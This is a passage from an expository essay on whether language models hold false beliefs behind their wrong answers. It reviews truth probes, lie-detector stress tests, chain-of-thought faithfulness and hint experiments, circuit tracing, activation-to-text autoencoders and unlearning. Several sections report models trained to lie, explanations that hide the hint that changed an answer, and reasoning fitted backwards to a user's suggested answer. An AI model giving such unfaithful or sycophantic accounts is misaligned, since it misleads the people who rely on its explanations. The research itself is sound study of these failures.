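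A supervised probe also learns to predict the researchers' labels, which are supposed to match the truth, while an investigator of spurious beliefs wants to know where the model departs from the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices well by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The resulting forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. In the same way, a probe could use a model's hidden states to produce accurate verdicts that the model doesn't share.

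A probe's mistakes are hard to interpret. If a probe scores "swallows are fish" at 0.9, the model may have a false belief or the probe may have made an error, and the usual test of a probe counts both as failures. Gekhman and colleagues reduce the problem by training mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, so that the labels should match what it believes. They also compare answers to the same question, which makes it less likely that their probe relies on negation or the subject matter. Their probe could still give answers higher scores just because they are well known, although that wouldn't easily explain why it scored Volvo Buses above BMW.

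Another method does without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a probe pairs of sentences in which one negates the other. Let *p*⁺ be its score for the positive sentence and *p*⁻ its score for the negated one. Training minimises the average of

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small if the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second is small if one of the scores is close to 0, which stops the probe from scoring everything at 0.5.

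When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple facts, the probes satisfied the formula very well, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In the last layer, positive sentences scored 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04. The probe could reliably tell which sentences contained "not", which was enough to satisfy both terms of the formula. Many other properties would also pass the test. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, also equals 1.

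Recent probes have their own difficulties. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models answering as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many did badly, especially at distinguishing right from wrong answers given by the same character.

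Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to state the opposite of what they believed, and used their chains of thought to verify the hidden beliefs. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though this was partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

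### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four standards partly to explain what these probes lacked. The standards apply to a representation, which is a pattern inside the model that we have a way to read, and a representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Under these standards, whether "swallows are fish" counts as a belief depends partly on how the model represents many other sentences.

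Accuracy allows for some false beliefs, because it requires only that the representation be mostly right about things the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We would first assume that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, and could later discover mistakes about economics. If a method correctly reads "sparrows are birds" and "trout are fish" as true for the model, and "trout are birds" as false, we have some reason to trust it when it reads "swallows are fish" as true for the model. Forward-Backward Beam Search has no comparable check.

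If a representation treats "swallows are fish" as true, coherence requires it to treat "the swallow is a species of fish" as true and "swallows are not fish" as false. It should also be consistent on combinations, such as "swallows are fish and Paris is in France". Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because we don't need to know which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't be confident that it is both. Testing an elicited sentence for coherence requires measuring the model's attitude to related sentences.

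Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work for different subjects. To test whether a model believes "swallows are fish", we have to train the probe on other sentences, because if we trained it on that one, labeled false, its output wouldn't be evidence about the model. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of tasks and found that a probe trained on one collection rarely beat a simple measure based on token probabilities when tested on another, except when the tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have several distinct notions of truth. A probe trained on facts about other animals might therefore work for swallows, but one trained on arithmetic probably wouldn't.

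Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but would be hard for us to interpret.

The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. In an experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and altered its hidden states to make true statements look false. If the model's verdicts change, it was using those states to judge the statements. For swallows, we would also want to show that making "swallows are fish" look false changes the answer about gills from yes to no, but doesn't change the answer about whether trout have gills.

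It's unclear how to carry out this experiment, because the question "Do swallows have gills?" doesn't contain the sentence "swallows are fish", so there may be no hidden state for that sentence that researchers could alter. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that researchers lack general tests of whether a model uses a belief, since nobody understands a model's overall procedure well enough to predict how each belief should affect its output. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would give very different answers.

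### Is there a fact about what a model believes?

Some sceptics argue that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who had more surviving offspring, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so is useful, and it might also be useful for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the sceptics' argument, along with the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

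The inconsistency of models' answers raises a more serious doubt about whether they have settled beliefs. Suppose a model affirms "swallows are fish" in one wording and denies it in another. If a person did this, we would look for a reason to discount one of the answers, such as that they were joking or had misheard. We would be assuming that the person has a belief about the matter and that one of the answers fails to express it.

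A sceptic can argue that we have no right to assume a model has a settled belief behind its answers. Its parameters determine a probability for every continuation of every text, and two wordings of a question are just two different texts, neither of them neutral. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a model can base its answer on anything that a prompt includes or leaves out, so no prompt can show what the model believes independently of context. Taking a vote among wordings doesn't help, because the result depends on which wordings we include. Looking inside the model doesn't help either if it represents truth in several ways and different probes disagree.

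According to the sceptic, once we have listed how the model responds to every wording of the question, saying that it *believes* swallows are fish adds nothing. If the sceptic is right, "it answered yes because it believed that swallows are fish" is neither true nor false. The same applies to "it really knew that swallows are birds", so the argument is as much a problem for the stored-truth account as for the spurious-belief account.

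The best reply is that belief comes in degrees, and that human beliefs are uneven too. People change their choices when someone describes the same options differently. They also have words on the tip of their tongue, which Gekhman and colleagues compare to a model's failure to produce an answer it can recognise. We still credit people with beliefs in such cases, and say that someone half believes something, or knows it but can't recall it just then. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that humans are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful, and that models could be too.

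How well this reply works depends on how inconsistent the model is about the subject. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the models already answered consistently, and the models continued to answer 76 to 96% of them correctly when the prompt changed. Despite that selection, it seems reasonable to say that the models believe the answers to most of those questions. The sceptic's argument is much stronger for a model that affirms and denies "swallows are fish" about equally often.

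In that case, "the model half believes that swallows are fish" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model said that swallows have gills, because it fits the opposite answer equally well. A useful explanation must specify when the model treats the proposition as true. For example, it might do so in short questions about anatomy but not in articles about birds, much as the model trained on a false law of gravity applied it in physics problems and rejected it in a text. An investigator could test this explanation by asking short questions about whether swallows have scales or fins. The explanation is more limited than "the model believes that swallows are fish", but it could be true even if the sceptic is right that no single belief is behind all of the model's answers.

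### Asserting something without believing it

Self-querying treats a model's "yes" as an assertion and assumes that the assertion expresses a belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 how closely assertion and belief are connected. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. But nobody could sensibly assert it, because people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it. Gemma's answer about the Volvo B58 comes close to Moore's example. If the probe is a good guide to what Gemma believes, then Gemma asserted that BMW makes the bus without believing it.

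In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this paradox. They used 200 propositions and 12 models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families). Each model judged whether a speaker makes sense when she says something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

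Rewording the sentences made little difference to the models' judgements, so they were not just reacting to a familiar form of words. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark makes sense here because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted the remark 53 percentage points more often than when Robin was asserting the sentence, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points. With reasoning off, the increases were 40 and 15 points.

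Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differ in what is true, what evidence Robin has and what she believes. In one task, a model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In another, it read a sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation. If the model interprets a sentence *u* by reasoning about who would say it, its ratings for each situation *s* should follow

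*P*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) · *P*(*u* | *s*).

In particular, a model shouldn't think that Robin may be in a situation where, by its own account, she would never say the sentence.

Most models at least sometimes ruled out a sentence for a speaker in a given situation, but accepted that the speaker might be in that situation when they read the same sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. When the models had to choose her words, nearly all of them allowed her to say that the walkway is not safe, so they followed the rule that we should assert what we believe, even against our evidence. Haiku and most of the Qwen and Gemma models also ruled out her saying "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when they read that sentence, they accepted that Robin might be in this situation. Without reasoning, the models in each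 family accepted between 2 and 34% of the situations they should have excluded, and with reasoning they accepted between 27 and 58%.

One possible explanation is that models recall a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin must have been thinking. Zheng and colleagues draw this conclusion from the models' written reasoning, in which the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. They don't treat it as proof, because written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers. They also note that they tested only English sentences built from templates, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

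The study concerns what models make of Robin's beliefs, so it can't show whether a model's own assertions express beliefs. But it is a recent example of the inconsistency that the sceptic relies on. The models' choices of what Robin would say suggest they accept that people should assert only what they believe. Their interpretations of what she has said suggest they think she may also assert something because her evidence supports it, whether or not she believes it.

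## Whether a generated explanation names what produced the answer

An investigator who looks for a false premise in a model's explanation has to assume that the explanation names what produced the answer. Both Forward-Backward Beam Search (FBBS) and asking a model why it thinks swallows have gills rely on this assumption. Since 2022, researchers have tested it by setting up cases in which they know or can find out what influenced the answer.

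A model that writes a chain of thought before answering can use it to reach the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer, although it might still describe what did. The FBBS template puts the explanation before the answer, but the search writes the explanation after the model has answered, to fit that answer. Evidence about explanations written afterwards is therefore the most relevant to FBBS.

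### Explaining first and answering first

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders in GPT-3-generation models. In their simplest test, a model reads a few sentences about who spends time with whom and what job each person has, then answers a question such as who hangs out with a student. For each of 250 questions, they checked whether the explanation was factual, meaning it agreed with the passage, and whether it was consistent, meaning it supported the answer.

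| Model and order | Correct answers (%) | Factual explanations (%) | Consistent explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

When the answer came before the explanation, the explanation matched the answer better but the passage less well. The same happened with the other two models on this test. On a harder set of questions adapted from HotpotQA, InstructGPT's answer-first explanations matched both the answer and the passage less well.

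We can also work out from the published percentages how often false explanations accompanied wrong answers. When InstructGPT answered before explaining, it got 113 of the 250 questions wrong, and 104 of those wrong answers (92%) came with an explanation that contradicted the passage, compared with only 17 of its 137 right answers (12%). Despite this strong association, the false explanations can't have caused the wrong answers, because the model wrote them after answering. A wrong answer can, however, lead to a false explanation. Suppose the passage says that James's only friend is a plumber, and the model has already answered that James hangs out with a student. It can hardly justify that answer without misstating the passage.

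Such an explanation could still be faithful. InstructGPT might have misread the plumber as a student, answered "James" for that reason, and then reported the misreading accurately. Ye and Durrett's test can't distinguish this from a justification the model made up afterwards. A first step would be to ask the model separately what the friend's job is.

### False claims that the model rejects elsewhere

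In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 would reject the false claims they had given in support of wrong answers when asked about those claims separately. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose the questions so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,791 is not prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 751. In a new conversation, it correctly denied that 9,791 is divisible by either number.

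Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they almost always committed to an answer before giving any reason. Zhang and colleagues also cite theoretical results suggesting that such models can't solve large enough problems about primes or connections in the single step that produces one token. They call a false claim in the explanation a "snowballed hallucination" if the model rejects that claim when it is presented on its own. On their account, the model makes these claims only to stay consistent with its first word.

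The rejection rates varied a good deal between the sets:

| Questions | False claims ChatGPT rejected | False claims GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flight connections | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

The headline figures of 67% and 87% are averages that weight each set equally. The 67% for ChatGPT should be 66%, because Zhang and colleagues' table lists 98 of 153 as 68.6% instead of 64.1%.

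These rates are evidence about whether a model believes the propositions in its explanations, since anyone who treated GPT-4's false justifications as its beliefs would have been wrong about most of them.

The correct reply about each false claim was no, so a model that habitually said no would also have seemed to recognise its mistakes. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4 could also affirm true claims. For example, it had said that a senator from New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When asked separately, it confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire but said that he attended Bowdoin College. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models affirmed true claims, which would have shown whether a habit of saying no explained the result.

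The claims that the models did *not* reject are better candidates for spurious beliefs. GPT-4 answered that a senator from North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, and named Willis Smith. In a separate conversation it affirmed that Smith's alma mater was Dartmouth, which is false. GPT-4 therefore held a false proposition that implies its wrong answer. It may have used that proposition, if it associated Smith with Dartmouth before writing "Yes", or it may have written "Yes" for some other reason and produced a senator's name afterwards. Asking about Smith can't show which happened, so even this case meets only two of the three conditions for certain.

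Telling the models to think step by step reduced their average error rates from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Most of the remaining errors still included false claims that the model rejected when they were presented separately (123 of 141 errors for ChatGPT, 55 of 58 for GPT-4). In one case, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from a city when there were two, and later said that the third didn't exist. Such a claim comes before the answer, so the model could have used it to reach the answer without believing it.

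The questions that Niwa and colleagues used are less extreme, because a model can often recall the answer to a science question at once. OLMo therefore might not reject 87%, or even 50%, of the sentences that FBBS elicited from it. If it did, most of the sentences that the method unlearns wouldn't be beliefs.

### Hints that explanations leave out

Another test supplies a cause for the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, keep the cases where the model switches to A, and look for the hint in the chain of thought. Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 and concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025.

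*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The overall rate was only 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. Young notes that earlier evaluations had found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

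A reader who sees only the final answer text learns less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning before the answer | 55.4 |
| In both the reasoning and the answer text | 32.3 |
| Only in the answer text | 0.5 |
| In neither | 11.8 |

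The answer text therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of cases, while the reasoning contained some trace of it in nearly nine out of ten. But these figures count keywords, so they can include responses that mention a professor's opinion without acknowledging that the answer followed it. The results depend heavily on the counting method. Sycophancy hints had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates in *Lie to Me*, but in this analysis they were the hints most often mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer.

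Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to choose the gyrfalcon as the best-camouflaged animal in the Sahara. The model might explain that gyrfalcons have sandy feathers and live in deserts, without mentioning the professor. It might even affirm both of these false claims when asked about them separately. An investigator relying on the explanation would then identify false propositions that the model holds, but miss the opinion that changed its answer.

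### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test is too strict. A chain of thought compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. If it does not mention the professor, it may be incomplete without misrepresenting the reasoning it does describe.

A repeat of the hint test used three small models (two Llama models and a Gemma model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) and three sets of questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed the test in every setting. The failures then went through other tests.

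One of these tests replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the model's answer changes, the chain was contributing to it and passes as faithful. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and up to 60% passed with one of the Llama models. With larger models, the figure reached 72% in one setting but was near zero in others. A test based on unlearning single steps often gave higher pass rates.

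This test is easy to pass. A chain that ended with "so the answer is B" could pass it, because deleting that sentence might well change the answer. Passing therefore shows that the model used the text, but not that the text describes how the model reached B. Even when deleting the chain changed 60% of answers, the other 40% stayed the same.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains for each question to see whether the hint would eventually come up. If *n* of the chains lead to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that a random set of *k* chains includes at least one mention is

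faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor's hint, the average for the Gemma model was close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many chains are merely incomplete.

The measure is bound to rise with *k* if any chain mentions the hint. If 16 of 128 chains mention it, a single chain has a 12.5% chance of doing so, but a set of 16 has a 90% chance of containing a mention. The flat results for the other hints could mean that mentions were very rare. Someone looking for the cause of an error may find it by reading many explanations when a single one omits it, but they would still have to recognise it among all the other causes mentioned.

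Their most informative experiment separates two ways in which a hint can influence the answer. The hint could act directly, or it could change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular question and chain. They define

direct effect = *p*(with hint, old chain) − *p*(no hint, old chain)

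indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new chain) − *p*(no hint, old chain).

The model wrote the old chain without the hint and the new chain with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 with no hint and the old chain, 0.35 with the hint and the old chain, and 0.30 with no hint and the new chain. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.20. The new chain would triple the probability of the hinted answer even though the question no longer mentioned the professor.

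With the professor's hint, the small models' chains had a clear indirect effect in every set of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. For one larger model, Qwen 3 32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the new chains made the hinted answer less likely.

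This is good evidence that chains of thought sometimes affect the answer rather than just rationalising it. If a chain includes the false sentence "gyrfalcons have sandy feathers", that sentence may have helped produce the answer. But the experiment swaps whole chains, so it doesn't show which sentence affected the answer, and it doesn't test whether the model believes any of them. A chain that the model had distorted to fit the professor's answer would also have a positive indirect effect.

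The basic rates are also somewhat uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to label whether each chain acknowledged the hint. Its labels matched their own judgements 80% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most chains omit the hint. Only 36% of the chains it labelled as acknowledging the hint actually did, and it identified only 31% of all the chains that acknowledged it. They repeated the deletion and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

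### Carrying the one

Hint tests show that an explanation leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) tried to find out by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in for part of the network, built from units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then mapped how these features influence each other to produce an answer, and checked the results by changing features in Claude itself.

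When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One gives a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues, who had asked the question, traced its computation again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

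The explanation is partly right, because Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to *do* arithmetic without such a guide. The two skills develop separately, so nothing ensures that they match.

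Each step in Claude's explanation is true, so an explanation can be unfaithful without containing anything false. If the rough route had settled on 82 instead of 92, and Claude had answered 85, a request for the fact behind this answer might have returned "3 + 5 = 8, so the tens digit is 8". That explanation would suggest that Claude forgot to carry, even though it never added the tens digits separately.

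Lindsey and colleagues traced the last-digit route and also tested it by intervention. The same feature for "6 plus 9" was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude seemed to work out the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. However, they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often Claude's explanations are wrong.

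### Explanations fitted to a fixed answer

Another of their examples closely resembles what FBBS does. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do directly. When a user suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.76. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to match.

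Claude derived the premise "the cosine is 0.8" from the answer 4. Anyone who read this chain of thought would think the premise led to the answer, because it is false, it comes before the answer, and the answer follows from it. FBBS deliberately carries out the same kind of search. In both cases, the premise's position before the answer doesn't show that it produced the answer.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers activated the features that normally signal that Claude knows an answer, and then asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. Claude said that he plays chess. The fill-in prompt would probably return something like "Michael Batkin is a chess player" as the fact behind this answer. But Claude gave the answer because the researchers had activated those features, which had nothing to do with chess. One could say that Claude falsely believed it knew who Batkin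 was, but that belief would be about Claude's own knowledge, and unlearning the sentence about chess would leave it in place.

Explanations written after an answer are sometimes correct. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. It then explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered, and suppressing them changed its suggestion to a symptom of a different disease. So the explanation named a proposition that the model had used. The explanation alone couldn't have shown this, because it would have been just as plausible if Claude had merely associated pregnancy with blurred vision.

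Snowballing is the criticism that applies most directly to the fill-in method, because in both cases the model supports an answer that is already fixed. Niwa and colleagues distinguish FBBS from what they call post-hoc explanation, in which they show a model the question and its answer and ask for the information that connects them. FBBS scores sentences more carefully, but both methods start from the answer.

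The hint tests examine chains of thought that models wrote before answering, so they don't directly measure how well FBBS works. If anything, they suggest that FBBS's task is harder, since even explanations that *could* have influenced the answer often leave out a known cause. Researchers could easily test FBBS directly by using hints to produce wrong answers, running FBBS on those answers, and counting how often it returns the hint and how often it returns a new false claim about the subject.

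Zaman and Srivastava's defence gives the fill-in method little support, because an indirect effect requires a chain of thought that the model reads before it answers, and OLMo answered Niwa and colleagues' questions without one. Zaman and Srivastava's point about incompleteness does apply. The sentence about gyrfalcons in the Middle East could name one of several real causes, even though FBBS returned nothing about the others.

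### Translating activations into text

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, an alternative is to translate its internal activations into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and shows which words would be most likely if it were the final activation. Zaman and Srivastava tried this on chains of thought that never mentioned the Stanford professor. Words related to the hint sometimes appeared among the top five, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. So the activations can contain traces of a cause that the explanation omits. But a word like "professor" can't be true or false, because it isn't a proposition.

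*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and answers in whole sentences. An investigator could give it the activations from "Do swallows have gills?" and ask what kind of animal the model thinks a swallow is. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such oracles have recovered secret information that researchers had trained into a model. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an answer that didn't mention fish would not rule out the belief that swallows are fish.

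Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. If its attempt is *ĥ*, training makes the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², as small as possible. To measure success, researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

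FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, and each read a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can be good enough to recreate an activation without being true. The description only needs to identify the activation for the reconstructor. For example, the verbalizer might write "swallows are fish" whenever a question mixes birds with the body parts of fish. The reconstructor could learn to recreate the right activation from that phrase even if the model never classed swallows as fish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't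 require descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep descriptions readable, they first train the verbalizer on summaries that Claude wrote, then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

Some evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an earlier experiment by Chalnev, in which a similar system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the system did, and Chalnev concluded that the 95.7% result mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions became more informative during training, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the descriptions also made false claims about the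 text the model was reading, at a rate that didn't fall with training.

This is a particular problem when searching for false beliefs because, as with a probe, the error may come from the model or the method. An investigator can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but has no comparable text for checking a claim about what the model believes. Anthropic reads the descriptions for general themes and looks for independent evidence before trusting them.

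These methods have come closest to recovering the false proposition behind an error in a case that Šekrst and Geld take from the original paper. In early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

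"The user is Russian" is false, and believing it would explain why Claude used the wrong language. The discovery of the faulty data is also good evidence that the descriptions reflected something real. But Claude could have learned from the data to answer certain English prompts in Russian without any belief about the user, and a verbalizer trained on ordinary summaries might well describe that habit as a belief. Šekrst and Geld's account doesn't mention anyone asking Claude about the user's nationality, or changing that part of the activation to see whether the language changed. The proposition also concerns one user in one conversation, unlike a stored generalisation such as "swallows are fish".

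Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a change in a different case, in which a task rewarded even numbers, according to Claude's descriptions. They edited the description so that the task penalised even numbers, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's activation, Claude's choices changed. They take this as evidence that the original description had revealed a belief Claude held before choosing. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may work like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the result would show that the edited content *can* affect Claude's choice, but not that a belief with the original content had been affecting it.

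A similar edit could test the swallow example if a verbalizer produced "swallows are fish" while a model was answering the question about gills. An investigator would change "fish" to "birds", add the difference to the activation and see whether the answer changed to no. To address Šekrst and Geld's objection, the investigator could add the same difference in cases where the model answers yes but the description contains nothing about fish. If the answer changed just as often in those cases, the edit would be supplying the information that swallows are birds, whether or not the model had used the false belief.

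## Whether removing a proposition changes the answer

Editing an activation affects a model only while it processes one text, so an investigator has to change the parameters to test whether a stored proposition produces an answer. If a model answers that swallows have gills because it believes that swallows are fish, it should stop giving that answer once it loses the belief, unless it has another reason for the answer. Niwa and colleagues applied this idea by making three models unlearn the explanations that Forward-Backward Beam Search (FBBS) had found for their wrong answers. The models then answered more questions correctly.

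### Training against an explanation

Ordinary training moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, *L* = −log *P*(text), which is large when the model assigns the text a low probability. Gradient ascent moves the parameters the opposite way, so the text becomes less probable. For example, if the probability of "swallows are fish" after the question about gills falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the loss rises from 3.9 to 6.2.

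For a question *x* that the model missed, let *b*⁻ be the explanation that FBBS found for the wrong answer *y*⁻, and *b*⁺ the explanation it found for the right answer *y*⁺. The training maximises

average of *L*(*b*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*) − μ · average of *L*(*b*⁺, *y*⁺ | *x*).

This makes the wrong answer and its explanation less probable, and the right answer and its explanation more probable. The weight μ is 0.5 and is unrelated to the weight λ in FBBS.

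Each loss covers an explanation and an answer together, so we can split it:

*L*(*b*⁻, *y*⁻ | *x*) = −log *P*(*b*⁻ | *x*) − log *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *b*⁻).

Raising −log *P*(*b*⁻ | *x*) makes the model less likely to write "swallows are fish". Raising −log *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*, *b*⁻) makes it less likely to conclude that swallows have gills *after* writing that they are fish. But that inference is valid, and a person who learns that swallows are birds still accepts that they would have gills if they were fish. Because the objective trains the model against both the false premise and the valid inference, an improvement could come from either change.

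### Errors on the training questions

Niwa and colleagues compared their method with two others that use the same kind of training. The answer-only method suppresses the wrong answer and strengthens the right one, without any explanation. The training-data method suppresses the training sentence that seems to have most influenced the wrong answer, and strengthens the evidence sentence supplied with the question. After training, all the models answered without writing an explanation.

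In each cell of this table, the first number is the percentage of earlier errors that the method corrected, and the second is the percentage of earlier right answers that stayed right.

| Questions and model | Answer-only | Training-data | FBBS explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, OLMo | 92.6 / 93.9 | 81.0 / 89.6 | 86.6 / 96.1 |
| HotpotQA, Pythia | 86.1 / 89.4 | 83.7 / 85.6 | 87.7 / 91.0 |
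| HotpotQA, RedPajama | 87.7 / 85.1 | 86.9 / 84.0 | 88.0 / 89.4 |
| SciQ, OLMo | 90.6 / 91.1 | 87.1 / 90.2 | 92.8 / 95.4 |
| SciQ, Pythia | 88.5 / 92.0 | 85.4 / 90.1 | 91.7 / 93.4 |
| SciQ, RedPajama | 89.0 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 87.1 | 89.3 / 91.4 |
| OpenBookQA, OLMo | 88.3 / 90.5 | 87.9 / 90.9 | 93.5 / 94.7 |
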